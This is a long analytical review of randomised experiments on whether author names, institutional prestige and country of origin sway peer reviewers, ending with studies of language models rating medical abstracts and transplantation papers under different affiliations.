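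Seeing names might also make reviewers equally lenient towards every paper, but "equally" can be defined in percentage points or in odds. If every paper's chance of acceptance rises by ten percentage points, from 10% to 20% for weak papers and from 50% to 60% for strong ones, the odds rise more for the weak papers (by a factor of 2.25, against 1.5). If most of the strong papers come from top universities, an analyst who works in odds will then find a bias against those universities. Stelmakh and colleagues prove that no test based on accept and reject votes can be reliable under both definitions. This probably matters little at WSDM, where average scores hardly differed between the groups.

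### What survives

Stelmakh and colleagues say that they neither confirm nor disprove the biases at WSDM. Tomkins and colleagues had already acknowledged the bidding problem in their own paper, warning that the two kinds of reviewer "are not identical". They added that the true effect might be larger than their estimate, because the manuscripts carried no names even for single-blind reviewers and some double-blind reviewers may have looked the authors up. They don't appear to have published a reply to the objection about noise.

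The drop in the number of bids is a reliable finding because it comes from directly comparing two randomly chosen groups and needs no measure of quality. The bidders' preference for top institutions is less certain, because Tomkins and colleagues adjusted for each paper's attractiveness using the number of bids from double-blind reviewers, which averaged only about six per paper and is therefore also noisy. Some preference for prestigious names is still the most likely explanation for the recommendations, especially for companies, but the odds ratios are not reliable estimates of its size.

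A later experiment with better randomisation supports the same conclusion. Uchida (2025), in *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations*, randomly assigned 245 reviewers to see author lists or not, then randomly assigned each of 657 submissions to two reviewers who saw the lists and two who did not. Reviewers did not choose their papers, so the objection about bidding does not apply. Hiding the names helped early-career applicants and applicants from institutions outside the top 20.

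In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues also had 530 conference submissions reviewed both with and without author names. Single-blind reviews favoured papers with more senior coauthors, which is closer to author prominence than to affiliation. Only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same under both systems, but the team attributes part of the difference to noise, since two sets of reviewers working under identical rules would also have picked somewhat different papers.

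### Hiding everything except the affiliation

In all of these experiments, reviewers saw either both the author's name and institution or neither. Gallegati, Favero and colleagues varied only the institution in *Don't judge the paper by its cover*, which used submissions to an early-career economics workshop. They found that submissions from elite institutions had an advantage when reviewers could see the affiliation.

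*Don't judge a paper by its cover*, a 2023 entry in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a trial at a Paris workshop for doctoral students and recent graduates. Applicants submitted extended abstracts and also served as the reviewers. The organisers removed the title, authors' names and acknowledgements from every submission, then made two versions, one with the submitter's affiliation at the top and one without.

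Reviewers were matched in pairs. Both received the same eight abstracts, but only one saw the affiliations. A computer chose the abstracts at random, excluding any from the reviewers' own institutions, so reviewers could not bid for abstracts from famous departments. Everyone from the same university was in the same group, to keep colleagues from comparing versions and discovering the experiment. Reviewers graded the research question, the writing and the research design from 1 to 10 and said whether they would accept the submission. They learned about the experiment only at the end of the form.

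This is a cleaner test of affiliation bias than the WSDM experiment. Author prominence can't influence reviewers, except in the rare case where one recognises the work, and random assignment removes the need to estimate quality from noisy scores. But the reviewers were mostly students with little refereeing experience, and they read abstracts rather than papers. If less accurate reading leads people to rely more on reputation, both features should make the gap larger than it would be at a journal.

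The public abstracts call the bias "substantial" but do not give its size. According to the registration, the team expected about 100 reviewers and calculated that they could reliably detect a change of about 10 percentage points in the share of submissions that a reviewer would definitely or probably accept. Under the usual assumptions, an estimate would have to exceed about 7 points to be statistically significant. So if the finding concerns acceptance and the sample was about as large as planned, the estimated gap is probably at least 7 points. However, estimates that only just pass the threshold in a small experiment tend to be too high.

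The abstract has changed across presentations. Favero (2024), *Judging the Paper by Its Cover*, included a claim that affiliation bias reduced the share of women and first-generation attendees at the workshop. The latest version, Favero (2025), omits this claim, which should carry no weight unless a full paper supports it. All three versions report that the bias comes mainly from reviewers at similarly ranked institutions.

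*Affiliation bias and conference inclusion* (Carreras, 2023) describes a smaller trial that the same team also registered in Turin. In it, 16 local doctoral students were to grade about 100 full papers, each read once with the affiliation and once without. The registry entry has no results, but a smaller gap than in Paris would fit the idea that reviewers rely less on reputation when they read more closely.

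### In-group favouritism

The finding about similarly ranked institutions suggests another cause for the gap, which psychologists call in-group favouritism. Reviewers at elite universities may favour submissions from elite institutions because the authors are people like themselves.

It makes a different prediction from statistical discrimination, which doesn't take the reviewer's own employer into account. Under that model, if all reviewers read equally well and had the same beliefs about which departments are good, those from modest and elite universities would give the same bonus. A bonus that comes mainly from reviewers at elite universities is therefore hard to reconcile with the simple version of the model.

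It does not refute the model, because reviewers' beliefs may differ. Someone at a leading department has met more people from other leading departments and may think more highly of their work, perhaps with good reason. To allow for this possibility, the team asked reviewers to sort universities into tiers by quality, to compare each submission with typical work from their own programme, and to say whether they would like to meet the author. If elite reviewers gave the bonus but rated elite universities no higher than other reviewers did, favouritism would be the better explanation. If they were also especially keen to meet the elite authors, they may have been looking for useful contacts.

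Shared taste could also look like affiliation bias. Economists at top departments may learn to like the same questions and style of writing, and would then prefer one another's abstracts even without seeing affiliations. The matched pairs do not remove this problem by themselves, because the plan was to pair each top-tier reviewer with a second-tier one. If the top-tier reviewer saw affiliations and the second-tier reviewer did not, the difference between them would include any difference in taste. But the random draw also put some top-tier reviewers in the blind group. If they showed no preference for elite submissions, taste would not explain such a preference among the top-tier reviewers who saw affiliations.

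Other evidence is suggestive but weaker. Aczel and colleagues cite studies in which reviewers were more positive about authors who shared their gender, country or scientific lineage. Inside Higher Ed reports on a study that found "academic in-group bias" in what journals published, though its authors conceded that editors might be using pedigree as a sign of quality. At WSDM, sharing a country with the authors had an odds ratio of 1.15, with an interval from about 0.7 to 1.9, which is too wide to show whether there was an effect. The regression had no term for the reviewer's own institution.

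If in-group favouritism is the main cause, the size of the gap depends on who reviews the papers. Suppose that reviewers at elite universities add half a point to elite submissions and other reviewers add nothing. A panel with 80% elite reviewers would show an average gap of 0.4 points, and one with 20% would show 0.1. Two experiments with the same manuscripts and affiliations could therefore produce different gaps because they recruited different reviewers.

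## One manuscript under famous and unknown names

At WSDM and the Paris workshop, each submission had only a few reviewers, so any effect of names showed up as an average over many papers. Two other experiments each sent a single manuscript to more than a hundred reviewers. Kanu Okike and three colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2016 that orthopaedic reviewers were more likely to recommend an invented paper when it carried the names of two eminent surgeons from prominent institutions. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, found a far larger difference when the same finance paper carried a Nobel laureate's name rather than a little-known colleague's. Neither experiment isolates affiliation bias, because Okike's team changed the names and institutions together and Huber's changed only the names.

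### Two eminent surgeons and an invented study

Okike, of the Kaiser Moanalua Medical Center in Honolulu, ran the experiment with Hug, Kocher and Leopold at *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*. The journal lets authors choose between single-blind and double-blind review. The researchers invented a study of communication and safety during surgery and planted five subtle errors in the manuscript. Half the reviewers got a version that listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, from prominent institutions, as authors. The other half got the same text without names or institutions. According to Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016), the experiment ran from June 2014 to August 2015.

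Reviewers knew that a study was coming but not which manuscript belonged to it. The trial's registry entry, University of Washington's *Testing for the Presence of Authorship Bias in Peer Review*, says they could opt out beforehand. The team did not register the trial in advance because a reviewer might find the entry and behave differently, so readers cannot compare the published analysis with a public plan that predates the data.

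Of the 256 reviewers who received the manuscript, 119 (46%) completed a review. *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (Retraction Watch, 2016) reports that 62 of them saw the authors' names and 57 did not. Acceptance was recommended by 87% of those who saw the names and 68% of those who did not. *Does author prestige influence peer review?* (Flemming, 2016) gives a *p*-value of 0.02 for this gap of 19 percentage points. Because the groups were small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 4 to 33 points. The two groups did not differ significantly in sex, nationality or reviewing experience (HealthDay, 2016).

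Okike told Retraction Watch that reviewers who saw the names also gave scores about one point higher on a ten-point scale, and that the difference was significant in seven of eight categories. One of these was the methods section, which was word for word the same in both versions.

The team had also predicted that reviewers would read famous authors less critically and miss more of the planted errors. However, both groups found fewer than one in five of the planted errors on average, with no significant difference between them. This is only weak evidence that they read equally carefully, because reviewers found so few errors that a modest difference would not have shown up. If reviewers found around 0.7 errors each on average, and the counts varied as much as counts usually do, one group would have had to find about 40% fewer for the difference to be significant. Okike also suggested that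 reviewers may have concentrated on larger issues rather than typos.

If the two groups did read equally carefully, the names affected how reviewers interpreted the text, as in the model of statistical discrimination.

A bigger problem is that Okike's team had no version with unknown authors for comparison, as readers pointed out in comments under the interview. Huber and colleagues add that part of the gap may come from hiding names rather than from the prestige of the names shown. At this journal, reviewers who knew that authors could choose whether to hide their names might have guessed that those who did were not famous. That would lower the blind ratings and exaggerate the bonus for prestige. But blinding does not make reviewers harsher everywhere, since average scores at WSDM were almost the same with and without names.

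Okike noted that several randomised trials from 1998 had found no bias in single-blind review. His team looked for bias towards the most prestigious authors and institutions, where they thought it might be greatest. Both findings could be right, because names may matter little for a typical submission but a lot when a paper is by two past presidents of the reviewers' own academy.

### A Nobel laureate and his former student

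Huber's team started with a real paper whose two authors differed greatly in standing. Vernon Smith won the 2002 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences and had about 54,000 citations on Google Scholar. Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher, had 42. Inoua had been Smith's doctoral student, according to *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper’s author is famous*, a 2022 news story. Both men also co-authored the experiment.

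Their paper argues that markets become unstable when people can buy goods to resell them. They submitted it to the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance*, whose co-editor Stefan Palan was on the team. Nobody had posted the paper online or presented it, so reviewers could not find out who wrote it by searching for the title. Each reviewer saw one author's name or none. The journal called the named author the "corresponding author", a term that allows for co-authors, so the team told no outright lie.

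The team invited 3,299 reviewers from a pool of more than 5,500 researchers who had recently published in 29 finance journals. It assigned each institution as a whole to one of five conditions, so that colleagues would not discover the experiment by talking to each other.

At WSDM, visible names could influence who reviewed which paper. Huber and colleagues avoided this problem by sending three of their five groups the same anonymous invitation, so these reviewers could see a name only on the manuscript. The other two groups saw the name in the invitation, which let the team test separately whether people are more likely to agree to review a famous author's paper.

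| Name in invitation | Name on manuscript | Agreed to review, of those who replied | Reports | Recommended rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Inoua | 27.9% | 101 | 65.4% |
| None | None | 35.4% | 110 | 48.2% |
| None | Smith | 29.9% | 102 | 22.6% |
| Inoua | Inoua | 28.5% | 114 | 51.8% |
| Smith | Smith | 38.5% | 107 | 18.7% |

### Who agrees to review

Among researchers who replied, 38.5% agreed to review when the invitation named Smith, compared with 30.7% across the three anonymous groups and 28.5% when it named Inoua. The difference between Smith and the anonymous groups was significant (*p* = 0.003), but the difference between Inoua and the anonymous groups was not.

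Smith's name probably did attract reviewers, but the size of the effect is less certain than the *p*-value suggests. The three groups in the table with identical anonymous emails agreed to review at rates between 27.9% and 35.4%. That spread of 7.5 points is almost as large as Smith's lead of 7.8. Luck alone would produce such uneven rates only about 3% of the time, so the groups may have differed in some other way. One possible cause is the order of invitations, because the team invited the most recently published researchers first and had to invite more people in some groups than in others.

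### Recommendations and ratings

The effect on recommendations is too large for such doubts to explain. Among reviewers who had received the anonymous invitation, 65.4% of those who saw Inoua's name recommended rejection, compared with 22.6% of those who saw Smith's, a gap of 43 percentage points (95% interval roughly 30 to 55). Acceptance, either outright or after minor revisions, was recommended by 9.9% of those who saw Inoua's name and 58.8% of those who saw Smith's. Rejection is the crucial decision at this journal because 93% of papers that get a chance to revise after the first round are eventually published.

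The gap consists of a 26-point bonus for Smith and a 17-point penalty for Inoua, both measured from the blind baseline of 48.2%. The difference in size between the bonus and the penalty is well within the margin of error.

Reviewers also answered six standard questions about the paper. About 20% of those who saw Inoua's name agreed that the data supported the conclusions, compared with about 35% of those who saw no name and nearly 60% of those who saw Smith's. Smith's name raised the ratings on all six questions, even the one about whether the figures and tables were appropriate. Inoua's name significantly lowered the ratings on three.

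Among reviewers whose invitation named Inoua, 51.8% recommended rejection, compared with 65.4% of those who first saw his name on the manuscript. Apparently the people who were willing to review an unknown author's paper were also more sympathetic to it. At a journal that names authors in its invitations, his disadvantage relative to blind review would therefore be less than 4 points instead of 17. The smaller disadvantage is not significantly different from zero, although the interval runs from about −10 to 17. Smith's advantage did not shrink in the same way.

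The anonymous invitation measures more cleanly how a name affects judgement, but the named invitation is closer to what an unknown author would experience at such a journal.

### Fame with the university held constant

Smith and Inoua both worked at the Economic Science Institute of Chapman University in California. Huber and colleagues considered the shared affiliation important because earlier research had found that institutions can influence reviewers. Since both names came with the same university, the 43-point gap is an effect of the name, most plausibly of author prominence, and does not show that reviewers favour famous universities.

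Strictly, this holds only for the comparison between the two names. The anonymous manuscript presumably left out Chapman as well, so the bonus and the penalty both include any effect of reviewers' opinions of Chapman. If reviewers considered it a weak place for finance, part of Inoua's penalty would be affiliation bias, and Smith's bonus would have been larger at a university they respected.

A full test would use four bylines, pairing both famous and unknown authors with both famous and obscure institutions. Okike's reviewers saw famous authors at prominent institutions. Huber's saw a famous author and an unknown one, both at Chapman. Neither experiment showed reviewers an unknown author at a famous institution. A test of affiliation bias needs that version most, to compare with the same unknown author at an obscure institution.

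Okike's 19-point gap could thus come from the surgeons' fame, their institutions or both. Orthopaedic surgeons are likely to recognise past presidents of their own academy, so fame probably accounts for a good part of the gap. But we cannot find the institutions' share by subtracting Huber's result from Okike's, because the experiments differed in field, manuscript and degree of fame.

A large effect of fame does not imply a large effect of affiliation. An author's own record is better evidence of a new paper's quality than an employer's reputation is, so a reviewer who relies on expectations should react more strongly to the author than to the institution. But the institution may matter most when the author is unknown and the reviewer has no other basis for expectations.

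Smith and Inoua also differed in more than fame. According to *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper’s author is famous*, Christian König-Kersting, a member of Huber's team, pointed out that Smith is white and has an "American sounding" name, while Inoua is a dark-skinned citizen of Niger. The team could not rule out that race or national origin influenced some reviewers. This could explain part of Inoua's penalty, but it explains Smith's bonus less convincingly, because the reviewers of the anonymous version had no foreign name to react to.

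### Halo or reasonable expectation

Huber and colleagues think the most plausible explanation for the recommendations is a halo effect, in which a good impression of a person carries over to judgements of their work. They doubt that personal ties played much part, since few reviewers can have known Smith. Reviewers also could not have won his favour, because their reports were anonymous. They concede that their data cannot identify the mechanism.

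Statistical discrimination would also fit the results. Smith won his Nobel prize for laboratory experiments on markets, so reviewers had some reason to expect a good paper from him on speculation. But Smith and Inoua wrote the paper together, and no reviewer saw both names. Reviewers who marked it down because of Inoua's name did not know that Smith had helped write it.

Heesen argues that an author's identity should matter more where readers have to take the work on trust. This allows a rough check on whether reviewers used names sensibly. The surgical manuscript reported a study that reviewers had not witnessed, while the finance paper mainly sets out a theoretical model, so the bonus over the blind version should have been larger for the surgeons than for Smith. The bonus was 19 points for the surgeons and 26 for Smith. Given the margins of error, these figures are too close to rank the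 two fields, but they show no sign of the predicted pattern.

### Missing reviewers and a single text

Of the 3,299 people Huber's team invited, 534 (16%) sent a report. A low response rate distorts the comparison between names only if different kinds of reviewers drop out under each name. In the three groups with anonymous invitations, reviewers agreed to take part in a study before they received the manuscript and saw any author's name. Of those who received it, 101 of 132 in Inoua's group and 102 of 129 in Smith's group sent a report.

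These losses are too small to reverse the order of the rejection rates. Even if none of the 31 missing reviewers in Inoua's group would have rejected the paper and all 27 in Smith's group would have, the rates would be 50% for Inoua and 39% for Smith. Okike's result would not hold under equally extreme assumptions, because more than half of the reviewers are missing. But their absence did not necessarily bias the result, since nearly equal numbers completed reviews in the two groups.

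Low response matters more for whom the results describe. Nearly a fifth of the researchers who accepted Huber's invitation did not consent after learning that their report would be part of a study. Those who stayed may have taken extra care to look fair, which would make the measured gap too small. Seniority does not seem to have reduced the bias. Highly cited researchers were less willing to review the paper, but those who did showed no detectable difference from other reviewers in how they responded to the names.

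Adding reviewers cannot make up for having only one manuscript. Suppose the true gap between famous and unknown names varies from paper to paper with a standard deviation of 10 points. The gap for one randomly chosen paper would then typically differ from the average gap by about 10 points, however many people reviewed it. The mean gap across 20 papers would typically differ from it by only about 2 points (10/√20 ≈ 2.2).

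Neither team picked its manuscript at random. Almost half of the blind reviewers wanted to reject the finance paper, so a name could shift the rejection rate substantially in either direction. The gap between famous and unknown names could be much smaller for a paper that nearly everyone would reject or accept, even if names influenced opinions just as strongly. A fair comparison between experiments therefore has to convert their gaps to a common measure.

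A study of many submissions, discussed by Huber and colleagues, suggests the opposite. Card and DellaVigna (2020) found that at four leading economics journals, submissions from prominent authors went on to receive substantially more citations than those from other authors. They concluded that referees and editors hold prolific authors to a higher standard. Fame can attract citations regardless of quality, but they dismissed this explanation after surveying economists. Huber's experiment did not need citations to measure quality, because the text was the same under every name. However, it tested only one paper, and a laureate and a complete unknown differ more in prominence than most authors an editor compares.

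## Abstracts from six disciplines rated by 4,000 scientists

In 2019 Nielsen and colleagues asked scientists around the world to rate one abstract from their own discipline, and varied the university and country listed for its authors. The 4,147 scientists in the analysis gave almost the same ratings whichever university they saw.

Each of the six disciplines had one abstract in three versions. One version named an elite American university, one a lower-status American university, and one a lower-status university in another country. The nine elite universities included Harvard, MIT and Stanford. The lower-status universities were all outside the top 100 in three general world rankings, but published enough to appear in the Leiden Ranking, which compares universities by how often other researchers cite their papers. The foreign universities were in Southern and Eastern Europe, Latin America,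 Asia, Africa and the Middle East, and had citation records similar to those of the lower-status American ones.

This design separates two cues that experimenters often mix. Comparing the two American versions tests the effect of the institution, and comparing the two lower-status versions tests the effect of the country. (The second comparison is less clean, because the team took author names from university websites in each country, so the names probably changed too.)

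Researchers in astronomy, materials science, political science and psychology supplied unpublished abstracts for their fields. For cardiology and public health, the team rewrote published abstracts until they no longer resembled the originals.

Raters gave the abstract scores from 1 to 5 for originality, credibility, significance for future research and clarity. The main measure was the sum of the four scores, which could range from 4 to 20. Raters also said whether they would open the full text if they came across the abstract online, and whether they would pick the abstract for a talk at a selective international conference.

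The team publicly registered its plan before collecting any data, so it could not choose an analysis to suit the results. It expected elite American universities to get the highest ratings and lower-status foreign ones the lowest. The plan required at least 429 raters per discipline, enough for an 80% chance of detecting differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, or 0.8 points on the 4-to-20 scale. To recruit raters, the team emailed 95,317 scientists, and about 7% of those with working addresses completed the survey.

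### Results by discipline

Average ratings did not differ significantly between the three versions in any discipline. The last two columns of the table compare elite with lower-status American universities, in points on the 4-to-20 scale. They are rough calculations from the published test statistics and group sizes.

| Discipline | Raters | *p*-value, all three versions | Measured gap, at most | 95% margin of error |
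|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 592 | 0.49 | 0.3 | ±0.5 |
| Cardiology | 609 | 0.23 | 0.5 | ±0.5 |
| Materials science | 546 | 0.48 | 0.3 | ±0.5 |
| Political science | 1,008 | 0.59 | 0.2 | ±0.4 |
| Psychology | 624 | 0.83 | 0.2 | ±0.5 |
| Public health | 732 | 0.72 | 0.2 | ±0.5 |

The calculation uses the *F* statistic, which compares the spread of the three averages with the disagreement among raters. For a given *F*, the gap between two groups of sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂ cannot exceed √(2*F* × (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)) standard deviations. In psychology, *F* was 0.19 and the groups had 216 and 205 raters, so the gap was at most 0.06 standard deviations, or 0.16 points. With the margin of error added, the 95% interval for psychology must lie within about 0.7 points of zero, while the interval for cardiology could reach about 1 point.

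A non-significant difference may only mean that there were too few raters. Nielsen and colleagues therefore added an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out a gap of 0.3 standard deviations or more in either direction. The data ruled out such a gap in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was elite against lower-status American universities in cardiology, where the gap must have been about 0.4 points, because a smaller one would have passed the equivalence test and a much larger one would have produced a higher *F*.

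The yes-or-no questions gave two significant results, which point in opposite directions. Public health researchers were less willing to open the full text when the lower-status university was foreign rather than American (odds ratio 0.63, interval 0.44 to 0.93). Political scientists were less willing to select the abstract for a conference talk when it came from an elite university rather than a lower-status American one (0.61, interval 0.41 to 0.93). Three measures, two comparisons and six disciplines made 36 tests, and about two of them would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone. This is why Nielsen and colleagues call the evidence for bias weak.

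Inattention does not seem to explain the result. At the end of the survey, the team asked raters which affiliation or country they had seen, and those who answered correctly showed no clear gap either.

### What an interval around zero leaves open

Pooling the six disciplines gives a much more precise estimate. The institution and country gaps were both close to zero, and their 99% intervals stayed within −0.26 to 0.28 points, or about a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction.

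Suppose a conference accepts the highest-scoring 20% of its abstracts, and scores are normally distributed. A bonus of 0.3 standard deviations, the limit in the equivalence tests, would raise an average author's chance of acceptance from 20% to 29%. A bonus of 0.11, the limit in the pooled analysis, would raise it to 23%. So the results for single disciplines are compatible with a bias that would matter a good deal to authors, while the pooled result allows only a small one. One of the journal's referees likewise remarked that 0.3 "isn't all that small". Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that even a small bias can add up if it recurs throughout a career.

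The yes-or-no answers are less conclusive. Their pooled 99% intervals range from an odds ratio of 0.68 to 1.35, which would change a 50% chance of selection to between 40% and 57%. The estimate of 1.58 for top universities at WSDM is outside this range, but its own interval starts at 1.09, so a modest bias would be consistent with both experiments.

These intervals also describe only six abstracts, and a different six might have given a different answer.

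An average near zero could also result from groups of raters responding in opposite ways. The registered plan included a check for this, which is relevant to the Paris workshop's finding that the bias came mainly from reviewers at similarly ranked institutions. Nielsen and colleagues found no sign that senior academics at top-ranked institutions responded differently from other raters. They also found no sign that responses depended on how often the raters were cited, how high they placed themselves in their field, or how fair they believed peer review to be. These results are weaker evidence than the main result, because detecting a difference in bias between groups takes a far larger sample than detecting an overall bias of the same size.

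### Country of origin

Two earlier experiments tested a starker contrast between countries. For *Does a research article's country of origin affect perception of its quality* (2015), Harris, Macinko and colleagues surveyed 899 faculty members at American schools and programmes of public health. Each read four published abstracts, two attributed to universities in Britain or Germany and two to universities in Malawi or Ethiopia. The team described the exercise as a test of speed reading. Participants rated, from 1 to 10, the strength of the evidence and how likely they were to recommend the abstract to a colleague.

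Only one of the eight comparisons was significant: participants were more likely to recommend a drug trial abstract when it was attributed to a rich country (6.05 against 5.68). On the same question, the other three abstracts scored slightly higher when attributed to a poor country, and the average gap across all four was almost zero. Eight independent tests would produce at least one false positive about a third of the time, and somewhat less often when the ratings are correlated, as the two were here. Harris and colleagues had strongly expected a bias and called the result less dramatic than anticipated.

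Harris then ran a more sensitive experiment with 347 clinicians in England, published in 2017. Each clinician rated the same abstracts twice, a month apart, with the source switched between a university in a rich country (Harvard or Freiburg) and one in a poor country (Addis Ababa or Mzuzu in Malawi). Comparing each clinician's two ratings removes the differences between harsh and lenient raters. According to Smith (2017), in *Strong evidence of bias against research from low income countries*, only three clinicians noticed the switch, and ratings did not change for control abstracts that listed Oxford as their source both times.

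*The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion* (Skopec, Issa and colleagues, 2020), a review that Harris co-wrote, gives the gaps on a scale from 0 to 100. A rich country's name added 4.5 points for relevance (interval 3.2 to 5.8) and 3.1 for likelihood of recommending the abstract (1.8 to 4.3). It added 1.4 points for strength of evidence, with an interval that just includes zero. Smith puts the drop in the first two ratings at around 25%, but a drop of 4.5 points would be 25% only if the clinicians' average rating were about 18 out of 100.

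People have read these numbers very differently. Harris told Reuters Health that research from poor countries "is being discounted prematurely and unfairly", while Nielsen and colleagues describe the improvement from a rich country's name as slight. A clinician in England can reasonably consider a study from Malawi less relevant to English patients without thinking it any weaker as science. The experiment found little or no effect of the country's name on ratings of strength, the measure closest to a referee's judgement of quality.

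Harris's team suggested that ratings for strength of evidence showed no clear gap because clinicians have well-known criteria for judging it. That fits the prediction that accurate reading shrinks the gap. Switching the journal's name between the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a little-known journal also didn't affect the clinicians' ratings.

Neither experiment can separate country from institution, since Harvard and Mzuzu differ in both. Nielsen's comparison of lower-status universities at home and abroad separates them better, and its pooled result shows no sign of a sizeable country effect. Real reviews may differ. Dumlao and Teplitskiy (2025), in *Geographical diversity of peer reviewers shapes author success*, compared different reviewers of the same manuscript across submissions to 60 science and engineering journals and found that reviewers favour authors from their own country.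 This is a preference for compatriots rather than for rich countries, but it helps authors in rich countries if most reviewers live there.

### Why the gap was so small

Raters in Nielsen's experiment showed little bias even though they read only an abstract. Under statistical discrimination, a short text should widen the gap between prestigious and other institutions, because raters have less evidence of quality to go on. Nielsen and colleagues also cite a 2006 study by Ross and colleagues of about 13,000 abstracts submitted to the American Heart Association, in which showing reviewers the authors' identities helped prestigious American institutions more than others. So affiliation can affect how reviewers rate abstracts, at least when they are choosing a real conference programme.

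The answers in Nielsen's survey had no consequences. One referee argued that such a light manipulation in an online survey was likely to have a tiny effect, and that status could matter far more in practice. The authors agreed and added this caution to their discussion. Reviewers whose verdicts count may favor famous universities because they fear recommending a weak paper, a worry that survey respondents don't have. But low stakes could also increase bias, because careless readers take shortcuts. High stakes also don't reliably produce a gap. Blank's trial at the *American Economic Review* used real submissions and found no evidence that hiding names changed the relative ratings of papers from high-ranked and lower-ranked universities.

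Low stakes are a plausible but untested reason for the small gap. A direct test would give the same abstracts to two random groups and let only one group's ratings decide a conference programme. Evidence from live peer review is scarce. Boudreau, who reviewed the published randomised experiments in a paper revised in 2026, notes that the subject has had little causal investigation.

Raters may also have guessed the purpose of the survey. A referee asked why the team had picked names as obvious as Harvard and MIT, which could prompt people to give answers that make them look fair. Nielsen and colleagues replied that they wanted a strong cue, and conceded the risk. But each rater saw only one abstract, with no other to compare it to, and could as easily have suspected a test of the authors' gender or the writing style. Suspicious raters would also have had to correct for their bias by about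 the right amount to produce a gap near zero. The low response rate is harder to dismiss, since the scientists most impressed by prestige may have been the least inclined to answer a survey about research assessment from two Danish universities.

Selective publication could exaggerate the effects reported in the other experiments. Suppose a famous university raises ratings by 0.1 standard deviations, and many teams test this with 100 raters per version. An estimate must reach about 0.28 to be significant, so if journals print only significant results, every published gap will be nearly three times too large. One of Nielsen's referees thought such selection was likely in this field and valued the study partly as a corrective. It is less clear how much of the selection happens in peer review. An experiment by Elson, Huff and Utz at a 2015 conference, described in Discover magazine, found that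 reviewers slightly preferred significant results. Researchers may also choose not to submit disappointing results.

The estimates from WSDM and from Okike's surgical manuscript are only moderately certain, so this filter could have inflated them. It cannot explain the 43-point gap that Huber and colleagues found between a Nobel laureate and a newcomer, because that gap is more than six times its standard error.

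The most likely reason for that contrast is that Huber's reviewers saw a famous person's name, while Nielsen's raters saw unfamiliar names at famous universities, a weaker clue to a paper's quality. Also, even the lowest-status institutions in Nielsen's study had fairly high status. A referee suggested using institutions too obscure for the Leiden Ranking, but the authors replied that raters might distrust institutions they didn't recognise, which was also the problem with Peters and Ceci's invented institute.

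## Language models judging medical abstracts and papers

In an early test of a language model for affiliation bias, von Wedel, Schmitt and colleagues paired each of 30 medical preprint abstracts with each of 30 affiliations of differing prestige (*Affiliation Bias in Peer Review of Abstracts by a Large Language Model*, 2024). They asked GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT, to accept or reject each of the 900 combinations. It accepted abstracts slightly more often when the affiliation came from a higher tier. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the difference as 1.7 percentage points, or about one extra acceptance for every 60 abstracts.

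The letter compared this with a difference of 12.5 points for human reviewers. Shen and colleagues conclude from this comparison that language models reduce affiliation bias to a negligible amount. Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) appear to describe the same result in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, but they count it as evidence that the bias exists, though they call the effect modest.

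### Where the human figure comes from

The 12.5 points almost certainly come from the American Heart Association study that Nielsen and colleagues cite. *Effect of blinded peer review on abstract acceptance* (Ross, Gross and colleagues, 2006) covers five years of submissions to the association's annual meeting, about 13,000 abstracts a year. Reviewers saw the authors' names and institutions in 2000 and 2001 but not from 2002 to 2004. The table gives the acceptance rates for abstracts from American academic institutions.

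| Institutions | Names shown | Names hidden | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly prestigious | 51.3% | 38.8% | −12.5 points |
| Not prestigious | 32.6% | 29.0% | −3.6 points |
| Gap | 18.7 points | 9.8 points | −8.9 points |

The 12.5 and 1.7 figures measure different things. The first is how much the acceptance rate of prestigious institutions fell when the meeting hid names, and the second is the difference between higher and lower tiers on the same abstracts. The closest human equivalent to the second figure in the table is the 8.9 points by which the gap between more and less prestigious institutions shrank. This is smaller than 12.5 because acceptance also fell at the less prestigious institutions. Part of that general fall may be unrelated to prestige, because reviewers who saw names also favoured American abstracts over foreign ones, and hiding the names reduced that advantage for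 every American institution.

Even the 8.9-point figure does not isolate affiliation bias. The two periods had different abstracts, so the gap could have shrunk for other reasons, and hiding the names concealed the authors' prominence as well as their institutions. Still, 8.9 is about five times 1.7, so GPT-3.5 probably responded less to affiliation than the heart association's reviewers did. It did not clearly respond less than human reviewers in general, since the scientists in Nielsen's survey showed almost no gap.

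The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and Shen and colleagues point out that the letter tested only that model, gave it only abstracts, and allowed it only to accept or reject them.

### Five open models and 200 transplantation papers

Shen and colleagues tried to fix these weaknesses. They collected 200 papers on organ transplantation published in 2024 and 2025, 50 from each quartile of a journal ranking. The first quartile is the top 25% of journals and the fourth is the bottom 25%. The model had to assign each paper to a quartile instead of accepting or rejecting it.

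The team used five open models, which anyone can download and run: Meta's Llama 3.3, Mistral 7B, Google's Gemma 2, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and a version of Qwen that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 model. Each model judged each paper three times, once with no affiliation, once with a prestigious one and once with a less prestigious one, for a total of 3,000 judgements.

The full papers were too long for the models to process at once, so the team used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program picks out relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. In a pilot with Llama 3.3 on 80 papers, this method and a medium randomness setting had given the best accuracy. If the team stored the affiliation with the paper's text instead of writing it into the prompt, the search may sometimes have missed it, which could have weakened the test of bias.

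The next table shows how many of the 200 papers each model placed in the top two quartiles. The prestigious affiliation was the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and the less prestigious one was the Walter Reed Army Institute. The *p*-values come from the team's test, which compares all four quartiles across all three versions.

| Model | No affiliation | NIH | Walter Reed | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
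| Llama 3.3 | 185 | 187 | 185 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 155 | 167 | 163 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 | 24 | 27 | 24 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen | 76 | 84 | 82 | 0.87 |
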